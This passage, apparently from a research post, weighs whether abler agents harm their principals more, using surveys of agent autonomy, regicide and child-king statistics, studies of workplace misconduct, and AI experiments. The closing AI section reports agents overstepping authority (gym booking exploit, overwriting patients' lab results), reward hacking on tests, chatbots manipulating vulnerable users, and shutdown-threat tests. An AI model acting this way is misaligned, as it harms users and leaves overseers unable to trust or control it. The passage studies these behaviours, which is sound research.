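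Agents got less supervision on harder work. On Anthropic's general service for developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on complex ones. If people give abler models the complex tasks, those models will have more unsupervised chances to cause a loss. But more autonomy doesn't always mean more risk. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude itself scored routine checks on computer systems at 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and retrieving patients' medical records at 3.2 and 4.4. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

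Capability is only one of the reasons people give when deciding what to let an agent do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Their decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether the action fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent and where the agent was running. Shoppers seem to care about keeping control. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Okta, in which only 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions or handle routine tasks. For most uses, more than half were willing if they could approve or undo what the agent did.

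Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. AI systems also became much abler during that year, so if incidents increased, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the models and how much to the permissions. The total effect matters most when AI agents take over decisions that people used to make, rather than just competing with one another for a fixed number of posts, and the survey suggests that this is happening.

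For AI agents, the total effect of greater ability on losses depends on the principal's policy for promoting them. With the figures from the invented example, a company that keeps every agent in a junior post will lose 10 less by switching to the abler model, while a company that promotes agents as freely as the firm in the example will lose 161 more by making the same switch. Anyone making a scaling claim about AI agents therefore has to specify how much authority people will give them.

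Agents can also take power that nobody gave them. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* describes an Australian man who asked an AI agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. Without his authorisation, the agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, booked classes weeks before booking opened and removed a person ahead of him in the queue. If a researcher counted the agent's access to the booking system as part of its authority and controlled for it, they would miss what the agent did to get that access. They would make the same mistake if they counted Richard III's crown as power he was given, since others made him protector but he took the crown himself.

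## How often do agents turn on their principals?

In the comments on Armstrong's post, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, one reader argued that the relevant evidence is how often child rulers lost their thrones compared with adults. No commenter gave the figures. Researchers have counted many dead and deposed rulers, mostly to answer other questions, and their counts provide some of this evidence.

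### How many kings there were

A base rate is how often something happens among all the relevant cases, including the uneventful ones. In *Minor Monarchs*, published in History Today, the historian Emily Joan Ward writes that nearly 100 emperors, kings and queens in Europe and Byzantium came to the throne before the age of 15 between 500 and 1500. If 20 of them had been deposed as children, the base rate would be about a fifth.

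Whether a fifth is a lot depends on how the adults fared. *Killing Kings* (Eisner 2011) found that 15% of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800 were murdered. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) followed 961 monarchs in 42 European states from 1000 to 1800, and about 35% of them lost the throne to enemies at home. *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin 2026) covered 1,948 rulers of 448 states from 1046 BCE to 1911 CE, and slightly more than a third of them died unnaturally.

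| Study | What it counts | Share of rulers | Per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Killing Kings* | Murder by anyone | 15% | 1.0 |
| Kokkonen and Sundell | Murder, forced abdication or death in civil war | 35% | 2.1 |
| Chen and Lin | Killing or forced suicide | 36% | 2.9 |

The figures in the middle row are calculated from published averages. Twenty depositions among a hundred children would seem high compared with Eisner's 15% but low compared with the other two. The fair comparison is with the middle row, because it counts depositions, but that row covers different centuries.

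These figures all include attacks by people who weren't the ruler's agents, so none of them measures how often agents betray their principals. The killers in Eisner's data include John Tzimiskes, a Byzantine general who killed his emperor in 969 and took his place, but also neighbouring kings, people avenging an insult, and a madman who killed Yusuf I of Granada at prayer. Chen and Lin include killings by invading armies. Kokkonen and Sundell leave out foreign enemies but count any rival at home, whether or not the king had trusted him with anything. The rate at which agents overthrew their kings in that sample must therefore be lower than 2.1 per 100 years, and lesser betrayals aren't counted.

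The choice of rulers also affects the answer. Chen and Lin report that Chinese rulers generally died by violence more often than European ones. But according to Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, Chinese rulers kept power as long as European rulers and were just as secure. The first comparison is about violent death and the second is about keeping the throne. Chen and Lin also found more killing when more states were competing, so a sample with many minor kingdoms will look bloodier than one limited to the great dynasties.

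### Counting years instead of reigns

Comparing the share of child kings who were deposed with the share of adult kings would make child kings look too vulnerable, because they have more years in which to be deposed. Suppose every king has a 2% chance of being deposed each year and would otherwise die at 55. A boy crowned at 5 has a 64% chance of eventually being deposed, while a man crowned at 45 has an 18% chance. The boys would be three and a half times as likely to be deposed, even though the risk in any given year is the same for both.

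Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare treatments, can also compare kings' risk of being deposed. The hazard is that risk at a given moment among kings still on the throne. A hazard ratio of 2 means that one king faces twice another's risk at the same point in their reigns, and a ratio of 1 means that they face the same risk. A king who dies naturally after twelve years on the throne counts as having gone at least twelve years without being deposed, so nobody has to guess how much longer he would have lasted.

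Kokkonen and Sundell used this method to test the economist Gordon Tullock's idea that kings were safest with an heir young enough to wait for the throne. They compared three ways of choosing the next king. Under primogeniture the eldest son inherits. Under election the nobles choose, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority the crown passes to the king's next brother.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
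|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Deposed, alternative coding | 8% | 21% | 43% |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Depositions per 100 years of rule | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Average age at accession | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |

The row for depositions per 100 years comes from dividing the share of kings deposed by the average reign. By that measure, elected kings were deposed at more than five times the rate of kings under primogeniture, although the share deposed was only three times as high.

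The kings who came to power youngest were also the safest, but primogeniture may have produced both effects. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore fitted models that controlled for factors including the succession rule, whether the state had a parliament, its religion, how often foreigners had deposed its kings, how long it had existed, and whether the king was his predecessor's son or brother.

With all this held fixed, the hazard ratio for age at accession was 1.02. At any given point in his reign, a king crowned at 31 was about 2% more likely to lose his throne than a similar king crowned at 30. A king crowned at 40 therefore faced about 1.8 times the risk of one crowned at 10 (1.02^30). The t-statistic, which measures an estimate against its uncertainty, was 3.10, and chance alone seldom produces a value above 2. The rounded figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.6 for the 1.8. The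 hazard ratio was also 1.02 in another set of models, which compared kings only with other kings of the same state.

The result is less clear with the definition of deposition used in John Morby's reference book *Dynasties of the World*. Morby did not count murdered kings as deposed, left out nearly all deaths in civil wars, and counted depositions by foreigners together with those by domestic enemies. Under his definition, the ratio was 1.01 (t-statistic 0.99), which is compatible with no effect of age or a small effect in either direction. At the unfavourable end of the 95% interval, a king crowned at 10 would be about a third more likely to fall in a given year than one crowned at 40.

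These data don't support the idea that younger kings were deposed more often. Kokkonen and Sundell's own coding suits the question better because it includes murder, and it shows that younger kings were safer.

### Where are the children?

However, Kokkonen and Sundell assumed that each extra year of age multiplies the risk by the same amount, whether the king is 8 or 48, rather than comparing children with adults. Most of their kings were adults, who therefore largely determine the result.

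An invented example shows how fitting a single trend could hide a real danger to child kings. Suppose 90 kings come to the throne at 10 and face a 3% risk of falling from power each year, 400 come at 25 and face 2%, and 410 come at 45 and face 3.5%. The children are 50% more likely to fall each year than the kings who start at 25. But the best-fitting single trend still shows the risk rising by about 1.5% with each year of age, which is close to what Kokkonen and Sundell found.

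The risk may have risen and then fallen as a ruler aged. Ward (2022), in a book on boy kings in north-western Europe between about 1050 and 1250, argues that a ruler's childhood posed far less of a challenge than his adolescence and youth. A single trend would not show such a rise and fall either.

The models also cover each king's whole reign, most of which he spends as an adult. Henry VI of England inherited the throne at nine months old, and his regents handed over power when he grew up. He lost the throne at 39, so he counts in these data as a king who came to power very young and was deposed, although his regents did not depose him. A boy king who reigned safely for forty years makes early accession look safe, even though regents governed for him during only the first few.

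The data on child kings leave out boys who were killed or passed over before they could be crowned. Violence against boy heirs was fairly common in the early Middle Ages. After the Frankish king Chlodomer died in 524, the uncles of his two young sons had the boys killed to stop them from claiming a share of power. Ward writes that by the 11th century youth was becoming an unconvincing reason for passing over a child's claim, which implies that it had been more convincing before. If nobles crowned children only when the throne was fairly secure, child kings would look safer than the average boy heir would have been on the throne.

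The data may misclassify the deaths of other boys. Kokkonen and Sundell counted only obvious murders, in which the killers used physical force, and ignored unproven rumours. That is sensible, because courts were full of such rumours, but it means that a regent who secretly poisoned a sickly child would not be counted as a murderer. The models that include age also cover only 858 of the 961 monarchs, since nobody knows the birth dates or family ties of the rest. A boy who reigned for only a few weeks may well be among those left out.

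The one contrary remark about young rulers is in the University of Cambridge's press release for *Killing Kings*, which describes young monarchs as "especially liable" to violent death because their grip on power was weak, but gives no figures. Eisner's sample begins in 600, so it includes the centuries in which killing boys was more common. Another possible explanation is that these kings were new to the throne, which the survival models allow for by comparing kings at the same point in their reigns.

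### A weak king and a clever minister

Even a perfect comparison of children with adults would only partly address the 2019 dispute. The capability gap between a ten-year-old king and his advisers is wide because the king is weak, whereas Hanson asked whether the boy would do worse with a cleverer adviser. As the reader who asked for the rates saw, the comparison can't show whether a gap becomes more dangerous when the adviser is exceptionally able, because advisers to children and advisers to adults are presumably about equally wise.

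Young kings also have to give their advisers more authority, because someone has to govern for them. Both the gap and the extra authority should make a young king easier to overthrow. Younger kings did not fall more often, which is mildly reassuring, but youth also has advantages that may have offset these risks.

Kokkonen and Sundell think a young king had a large advantage. Courtiers stay loyal partly because they expect the king to go on rewarding them. A king of twelve can offer decades of favours, but an old king can't promise them for long, and as his death approaches everyone starts preparing for the struggle to replace him. The hazard ratio for age measures the net effect of this advantage and the dangers of a young king's weakness, so those dangers could be substantial and still not show up in it.

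Succession rules seem to have affected a king's risk of deposition more than his age did. With other factors held fixed, the risk was about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. The estimate was much the same when Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself at other times, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because primogeniture was used where kings were already strong. They also cite Eisner's finding that murders of European rulers fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the 11th century to 0.19 in the 18th. A decline in courtiers' abilities is an unlikely explanation for that fall. This supports Armstrong's argument that betrayal depends on whether institutions restrain the agent, even though his child kings may not have been in unusual danger.

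The Chinese evidence is harder to reconcile with Hanson's optimism, because some of it concerns regents. Chen and Lin found that a ruler was more likely to be killed if he had relied on a regency of ministers when he came to the throne. This finding is closer to Armstrong's worry than anything in the European figures. It doesn't prove that the ministers were the cause, since an emperor might leave his heir to them because the succession was already in doubt. Chen and Lin also found that the risk was higher for rulers whose predecessors had died unnaturally and lower for rulers who had named a successor.

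Female regents seem to have been safer for emperors than ministers were. *Matriarch for the Patriarch* (2025), a working paper on China's child emperors, reports that women who governed for them could make their reigns more stable. Chinese culture protected these women from political purges and discouraged them from seizing power. A minister acting as regent might fear what the emperor would do to him later, and might hope to replace him first. An empress dowager had less reason to fear the emperor or to try to replace him. This explanation doesn't depend on the women being less able than the ministers.

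The European data also hint at the role of motive. Kings whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to be deposed as kings whose sons did. A brother is closer to the king in age than a son is, so he may not live long enough to inherit peacefully. However, a brother who overthrows the king usually takes the throne, so some brothers were successors only because they had deposed the king. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge this problem, and the true difference is probably smaller.

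### Why nobles backed a boy

Ward gives several reasons why powerful men supported child kings when they could have got rid of them. Many had already committed themselves. Kings took their young sons to meetings with other rulers, had them crowned early and made people swear loyalty to them. In 1212, for example, William, King of Scots, and his son Alexander swore to support the four-year-old Henry, the future Henry III of England. (Four years later Alexander was fighting on the side of Henry's French rival, so such oaths had their limits.)

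Inheritance customs were also changing, which left boys with fewer adult relatives who could claim the throne. Medieval people worried more about tyrants, kings who ignored advice and having no king at all than about having a child as king. When the twelve-year-old Malcolm IV inherited Scotland in 1153, the monk Ælred of Rievaulx observed that a boy could sometimes rule better by taking counsel than he would later by relying on his own power.

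That last reason offers a principal only limited comfort, because the nobles gave the counsel and benefited from a king who had to follow it. They might defend his throne for years because the arrangement enriched them. This would count as a success in a tally of depositions, however much of the royal income they were taking.

### Losing power but keeping the crown

One of Armstrong's examples would not appear in such a count. The Guangxu Emperor spent his last ten years under house arrest while Cixi governed, but he was still emperor when he died in 1908. Kokkonen and Sundell deliberately leave regents out of their list of rulers and treat them as servants of the child, which makes sense in a study of who holds the throne. But their data would miss a regent who kept real power for years after the king grew up, as long as the king kept his title.

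Regents were often slow to give up power. *Child Emperor vs Empress Dowager* (2020), an article about the Western Xia, a state in what is now north-western China, explains that by the time a child ruler came of age, the regent had spent years building influence at court and in the army. A teenage emperor had to take power from his regent, who in China was typically his mother, before he could rule for himself, and some never managed it. The female regents who made the throne safer could therefore still deprive the emperor of much of his power.

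A child ruler's subjects could suffer too. Xiong (2024), in *Minor monarchs*, found that child emperors in China coincided with peasant revolts, nomadic attacks and falling state revenue. Child emperors were also more common towards the end of a dynasty, so dynastic decline may have produced them rather than the reverse. To check, Xiong looked at emperors who had died early of natural causes, since such deaths can put a child on the throne whether or not the state is in decline. The link between child rulers and these troubles remained.

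The link was stronger after the transition from the Tang dynasty to the Song, when emperors gained much more power relative to the civil service. This suggests that powerful officials weren't the main danger to a child's realm, since the harm should otherwise have shrunk as they lost power. Xiong's explanation is that weak leadership does more damage where institutions don't constrain it. Some of that damage isn't agency loss, because even a loyal regent might have struggled to command an army in the name of a six-year-old.

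## What do studies of human workers and officials find?

Many employers give job applicants intelligence tests, and psychologists can compare the scores with what people later do at work. They use the term "counterproductive work behaviour" for voluntary acts that harm an employer or the people who work there, such as theft, sabotage, bullying and pretending to be ill. Such acts are called "misconduct" here.

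*Cognitive ability predicts objectively measured counterproductive work behaviors* (Dilchert, Ones and colleagues, 2007) was the first study devoted to ability and misconduct. It compared the scores of a large group of applicants for law-enforcement jobs on a standardised test of cognitive ability with formal records of incidents at work, such as physical violence and destruction of property. People with higher scores had fewer incidents, though the relation was modest. *Police Officer Selection validation project* found that a test for recruits also predicted negative incidents in police files, in a sample of 159.

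Dilchert and colleagues found that the ability test predicted incidents but education did not. That is a reason not to infer much about ability from the fraud examiners' figures on degrees and losses. The same caution applies to politicians, whose schooling is easier to look up than their test scores.

### Better behaved, or better at not getting caught?

Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance*, pooled 35 studies and found almost no correlation between ability and misconduct (−0.02, where 0 means no straight-line relation and −1 means a perfect straight-line fall in misconduct as ability rises). Abler workers did somewhat more for their employers beyond the job description, such as helping colleagues (a correlation of 0.23 in 43 studies). For misconduct, five broad personality traits together mattered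 much more than ability.

The correlation between mental ability and misconduct depended on who reported the misconduct. It was about zero when workers reported on themselves and slightly negative when the information came from supervisors or records, according to Harris's doctoral dissertation, *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on the Link Between Personality* (2020). *There's a problem with assuming the most intelligent candidates make the best employees* (Fradera, 2014) calls the negative correlation significant. But Harris notes that the confidence intervals for both figures included zero, so the difference between them may be partly noise.

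If the split is real, it may be because abler workers do as much wrong as anyone else but other people notice less of it, which psychologists call differential detection. Or abler workers may behave better because they foresee the consequences, and the self-reports fail to show it. That could happen if the worst offenders are less able on average and also the least willing to confess.

We can't tell from records alone whether abler workers misbehave less or are caught less often. Suppose 10% of the abler half of a workforce misbehave, as do 10% of the other half. If supervisors catch 30% of the abler offenders and 50% of the others, the files will show misconduct by 3% of the abler half and 5% of the rest. The files would look the same if those were the true rates of misconduct and supervisors caught every offender. The correlation between ability and recorded misconduct is only about −0.05,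 so even a large gap in detection would produce a "slightly negative" result.

The split fits differential detection better, since better behaviour should show up in self-reports too. However, Harris points out that earlier research on crime and on work gave the detection idea no clear support, and that both explanations could be true. Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues thought it unlikely that supervisors just give able workers the benefit of the doubt, because more objective measures gave much the same result as supervisors' ratings. That helps to rule out favouritism, but someone still has to notice an incident before it is recorded.

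### What workers in Dunedin admitted

One of the best studies based on self-reports found that abler people behaved slightly worse at work. *Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study* (Roberts, Harms and colleagues, 2007) used data on people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Researchers had tested their IQ at ages 7, 9, 11 and 13. At 26, the 930 who had recently had a job answered confidential questions about their conduct at work over the past year. They had reason to trust the research team, because they had been answering its questions about crime, drugs and sex for years.

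Roberts and colleagues expected the abler children to have become better-behaved employees. Instead, childhood IQ had a correlation of +0.10 with overall misconduct.

| What people admitted | Share who admitted it | Correlation with childhood IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving late | 51% | +0.03 |
| Being drunk or on drugs at work | 19% | +0.04 |
| Using equipment without permission | 17% | +0.15 |
| Stealing things | 17% | +0.11 |
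| Claiming pay for hours not worked | 4% | +0.03 |
| Stealing money | 1% | +0.09 |
| Damaging property on purpose | 1% | −0.03 |

The correlations for theft are small, as any correlation with a rare act has to be. For a yes-or-no answer, the correlation equals the gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who said yes. The correlation of 0.11 for stealing things means a gap of about 4 IQ points. The correlation of 0.09 for stealing money means a much larger gap, about 13 points, but only about nine people said they had stolen money, too few for a reliable estimate.

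Roberts and colleagues suggest two reasons why abler people steal more: they may feel more entitled to their employer's property, or they may get jobs with more to steal. A sheep shearer, for example, has little opportunity to take office supplies. If the second explanation is right, this is another case in which abler people cause more losses because they are given more authority.

Their own figures give that explanation only limited support. Childhood IQ correlated at 0.44 with job level, and job level correlated at 0.07 with stealing things. If ability led to theft only through job level, the correlation between IQ and stealing things would be about 0.44 × 0.07 = 0.03, but it was 0.11. Stealing money had practically no relation to job level. When the researchers controlled for job level, power over staff and pay, autonomy, job satisfaction, personality and teenage behaviour, the weight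 on IQ in predicting overall misconduct fell only from 0.10 to 0.08. But their measure of job level combined things like prestige, wages and education. A bar worker might score low on it and still handle cash all evening, so these numbers could understate the role of opportunity.

The abler children, who later admitted to a little more pilfering at work, had been slightly less likely to develop conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of fighting, stealing and similar behaviour (a correlation of −0.12).

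The Dunedin sample also differs from the police sample in a way that could explain the opposite results. Roberts and colleagues point out that most research on employees is done within a single organisation, where everyone may know that management takes theft seriously, and abler employees may be quicker to respond. The Dunedin participants had jobs ranging from slaughterer to government officer.

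### Records, ratings and temperament

A newer meta-analysis, *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Nye, Ma and Wee, 2022), appears to support Dilchert and colleagues. The estimated correlation between general ability and misconduct was −0.07 when someone rated the worker and −0.21 when the measure was objective.

The second figure is less reliable than it looks. Nye and colleagues fitted a single model to 896 correlations between ability and many kinds of performance, including task performance and results in training. The model adds 0.14 to the strength of a correlation whenever the measure is objective, whether the study concerned misconduct or sales. The gap between −0.07 and −0.21 therefore doesn't measure how ratings of misconduct differ from records of it. When Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues compared the two, they found no meaningful difference. Nye and colleagues' model also weakens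 correlations by 0.11 when researchers tested ability first and measured performance later, so its estimate for a study designed like the police one is only about −0.10.

Even if the average is near zero, the relation between ability and misbehavior could also differ from person to person. *Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior* (2024) starts from the idea that ability can restrain only people who are tempted to misbehave. The researchers surveyed 1,412 full-time American workers in 2016 and another 1,241 in 2020. The workers solved reasoning puzzles, answered personality questions and reported how often they misbehaved at work. The researchers combined conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability into one trait they called "stability".

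In both samples, higher ability was associated with less misconduct among people low in stability, but not among people high in it. In the first sample, this association held for people more than 0.58 standard deviations below average in stability, and in the second, for everyone up to 0.80 above average. If stability follows a bell curve, that is 28% of workers in the first sample and 79% in the second.

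Unexpectedly, in the first sample, among people more than about one standard deviation above the average in stability, abler workers reported *more* misconduct against their employer. The researchers suggest that some of it, such as taking long breaks, may be a sensible way to cope with stress. They advise caution because the second sample did not show this pattern.

Since these were self-reports, differences in what supervisors notice can't explain the pattern. The theory behind it is that abler people foresee the consequences of their actions, but that is reassuring only where misconduct would harm the person who commits it. Someone with foresight won't steal an office laptop in front of a camera, but may still seize power if nobody can stop him.

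The interaction with personality needs more testing. *The Moderating Role of Personality* (Jacobsen, 2025), a master's thesis, found no sign of it, and no relation between ability and self-reported misconduct. It also found no significant relation between personality and misconduct, which other researchers regularly find, so it may have missed real effects. *Do general mental ability and narrow abilities predict counterproductive work behavior?* (Nye and Wee, 2025), a review chapter, describes research that directly links ability to misconduct as relatively scarce, and turns to criminology for ideas about how the two might be connected.

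Criminologists have found more consistently that abler people offend less, but mostly in studies of adolescents. Fradera suggests that the workplace looks different because people with low ability and a strong tendency to misbehave often drop out before they get a job. This hiring filter would again make abler employees look worse, because the less able employees they are compared with would be better behaved than less able people in general.

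### Managers' accounts and taxes

Managers of large companies can do much more damage than most of these workers could, and accounting researchers have looked for signs of it in company accounts. They usually infer managers' ability from how much revenue a company gets from its resources compared with others in its industry, after allowing for things like its size. This measure is less direct than an intelligence test, and a company with a popular product might score well under a mediocre manager.

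Demerjian, Lev and colleagues (2013), in *Managerial Ability and Earnings Quality*, found that companies with abler managers later had to correct their published accounts less often and made smaller errors in estimating how many customers would fail to pay. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if abler managers manipulated their accounts more. The measure of ability should have biased the results towards showing more manipulation by abler managers, because managers who inflate their revenue look abler than they are.

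It isn't clear how much of this reflects loyalty. Accounts go wrong through honest mistakes as well as fraud, and an able manager who makes fewer mistakes doesn't by itself mean a smaller agency loss. Errors are also corrected only when someone finds them, and Dyck and colleagues' work on Arthur Andersen's former clients suggests that most serious misstatements stay hidden. *Managerial Ability and the Quality of Firms’ Information Environment* (2018) describes Demerjian and colleagues' evidence on the accounting estimates known as accruals as "somewhat mixed".

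Studies of tax avoidance disagree on whether abler managers avoid more tax or less. In *The Role of Managerial Ability in Corporate Tax Avoidance*, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of managerial ability was associated with a 3.15% reduction in the tax rate a company actually paid over one year, and 2.50% over five years. The abler managers did more state tax planning and shifted more income to foreign tax havens. By contrast, *Managerial ability and tax aggressiveness* found that abler managers were less aggressive about tax, especially at companies more concerned about their reputation. Its design is better at separating the manager's effect from the company's, because it compared each company with itself over time and used changes of chief executive.

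Settling this disagreement wouldn't tell us much about agency loss, because a company's tax rate doesn't show whether tax avoidance helped or harmed its shareholders. A manager who legally cuts the tax bill usually benefits the shareholders at the expense of the government, which isn't the manager's principal. Avoidance harms shareholders when it brings fines or a scandal, or when the complicated arrangements help managers hide money from them.

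A better test would use ability scores that don't come from company accounts. Adams and colleagues had military test scores for Swedish chief executives, and Dal Bó and colleagues studied the ability of Swedish politicians, but both examined who gets to the top. The men took the military tests at 18, before they held any position they could abuse. Linking such scores to later findings of fraud or corruption would address the question much more directly.

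### What a correlation near zero leaves open

The research on ordinary employees supports Hanson's impression of smart agents better than anything he cited. It is fair evidence that abler workers don't commit everyday misconduct much more often than others, and weaker evidence that they commit it less often. Estimates of the link between ability and misconduct run from about −0.2 to +0.1, and the negative ones come mostly from sources that record misconduct only when someone notices it.

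The narrow range of ability among people who do the same job weakens any correlation, but the effect is fairly small here. The range is narrow because employers turn away many of the least able applicants. Nye and colleagues found that the spread of ability in their samples was on average 89% of the unrestricted spread, while earlier meta-analyses had put it at about 65%. Correcting a weak correlation roughly means dividing it by that ratio, so a raw figure of −0.10 would become −0.11 with the first ratio or −0.15 with the second, which is still weak. This correction assumes that the relation follows the same straight line among people outside the sample, and it can't show what happens with agents far abler than anyone in it.

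The larger difficulty is that these studies mostly count acts rather than measure losses. An agent's propensity is how often it misbehaves when it has the opportunity, but a principal's loss also depends on how much harm each act does. The Dunedin researchers recorded each kind of misconduct as a yes or a no, so a worker who took a box of pens and one who stole a warehouse's entire stock would each have counted once for stealing. If abler employees steal as often as others but take more each time, their employers lose more, and a study of this kind won't detect the difference.

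A study of everyday misconduct is even less able to detect a difference between abler and less able employees in rare, disastrous acts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 employees ruins their firm, and all of them are in the abler half of the workforce. The correlation between being in the abler half and ruining the firm would still be only about +0.03.

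## What do experiments on AI systems find?

Researchers can give ten AI models the same task, files and permissions, run each model hundreds of times and record everything it does, including in the uneventful runs. Nobody could give the same boy king to ten regents and see which of them took the crown. The abler models get no more authority than the others, so authority can't explain differences in their conduct. Researchers can also change one detail, such as whether the model has anything to gain by misbehaving, and run the test again.

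Many of these experiments measure reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the intended work. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, asked AI agents to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log file. The honest method takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 model instead took two steps to find the grading program's answer file and copy out the answers. In ordinary use, a programmer who relies on automated tests suffers an agency loss when an agent writes code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

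Some experiments have found that abler models misbehave less, others that they misbehave more, and one found both.

### One study, opposite results

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used reinforcement learning to further train 11 chatbots of different sizes, rewarding them for satisfying simulated users. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning that they preferred being told what they wanted to hear, even when it would harm them. When one such user, an aspiring fashion model, asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, a chatbot replied that the user would be "a fool not to try". The chatbots could also have earned a high reward by pleasing users in harmless ways, such as by asking them questions.

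The researchers measured how much more harmfully each chatbot treated gameable users than other users, and compared the results with the chatbots' size and general capability.

| Setting | Correlation with size | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot acting as a therapist | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| General chatbot giving advice | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Chatbot discussing politics | +0.72 | +0.76 |

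These are rank correlations, so +1 would mean that each chatbot exploited users more than every smaller one, and −1 would mean the reverse. Larger chatbots were safer as therapists and more harmful in the other two roles.

The first two settings are very similar, since in both a user considering something harmful asks a chatbot about it. To find out why the results differed, the researchers changed the general chatbot into the therapist one step at a time. Telling it that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The correlation came close to the one for therapists only after they also told the chatbot which users were vulnerable and removed the differences in how the two kinds of user wrote. Their explanation is that larger models respond better to plain warnings but are also better at noticing when someone is seeking approval, so the same skill would protect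 users in one setting and harm them in another.

Larger size alone did not protect users. Two mid-sized models with no safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while safety-trained chatbots the same size as those two did so little or not at all.

The sample is small, and five of the 11 chatbots came from one family. The largest had 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the strongest current models have. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the reversal would appear in models that large.

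### Less cheating, or less need to cheat?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that abler models did less reward hacking. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file reader to an operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The researchers defined the reward-hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

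Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap.

This result may partly reflect skill, since a weak programmer can build every feature honestly and still fail to make them work together. Suppose a weak model passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, and a perfectly loyal model of the same ability would have passed 65% of the hidden ones. Disloyalty would then account for only 5 points of the 35-point gap. Zhao and colleagues had no loyal model of equal ability for comparison, so they couldn't separate disloyalty from lack of skill. But some of what they found was plainly hacking. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the visible tests.

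*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar decline in hacking as models that handle both images and text get larger. The largest still hacked at a rate of 11.9% in the most favourable condition.

An abler model may also hack less because it can do the work honestly. When Thaman made a set of tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts, all 13 models tested hacked more often. Two of Anthropic's Claude models that had never hacked on the standard tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the harder ones, although increases that small could be chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that most of five models hacked more as tasks got harder. In SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points for small programs and 100 points for the largest.

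If principals give more capable models harder work, the models could hack less on every fixed set of tasks but just as often as before in practice. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) raise this possibility about their own results in *EvilGenie*. They gave ten models 154 difficult programming problems and left the test files where the models could read and edit them. Overall, they found no significant trend in hacking by model release date. Hacking fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had moved to harder tasks.

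The data also contain few cases of cheating. In a separate part of the study, OpenAI's coding product Codex wrote answers directly into its program on one of 145 clearly stated problems. When cheating is that rare, a study of this size could easily miss a doubling of the rate.

### Siblings and successors

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences between them other than ability. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) did this for nine product families in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They put each model in 40 invented workplaces where it could meet a target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as entry errors and overwrote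 them.

The newer model broke rules more often than its predecessor in four families and less often in five. The only two changes clearly larger than chance would explain were increases, from 40.0% of runs to 62.8% for xAI's Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT. However, the severity of the misconduct clearly fell in three other families.

The researchers also compared larger and smaller models of the same generation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke the rules in 10 of 80 runs where the smaller gpt-oss-20b had followed them. The reverse happened in 4 runs. In some of the failures, the larger model had read the source code of its tools and found settings it could abuse, while the smaller one had used the tools as supplied. In Alibaba's Qwen family, by contrast, the larger model did better than the smaller one in 13 runs and worse in 1.

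If size made no difference and the runs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would turn up about 18% of the time, so the gpt-oss result is weak evidence. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would turn up about once in 550 times. That is much stronger evidence that the two Qwen models differ, but not that size is the reason. Alibaba hasn't released the larger model's weights, and the comparison relies on the unverified assumption that the company trained both models in the same way.

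In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more improvement. They placed ten models in 35 simulated office jobs. Each model came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to counter it, such as by deceiving or pressuring a colleague. The researchers then repeated the test without the threat, the opportunity or both. The table shows how often eight of the models misbehaved, as a percentage of runs.

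| Model | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
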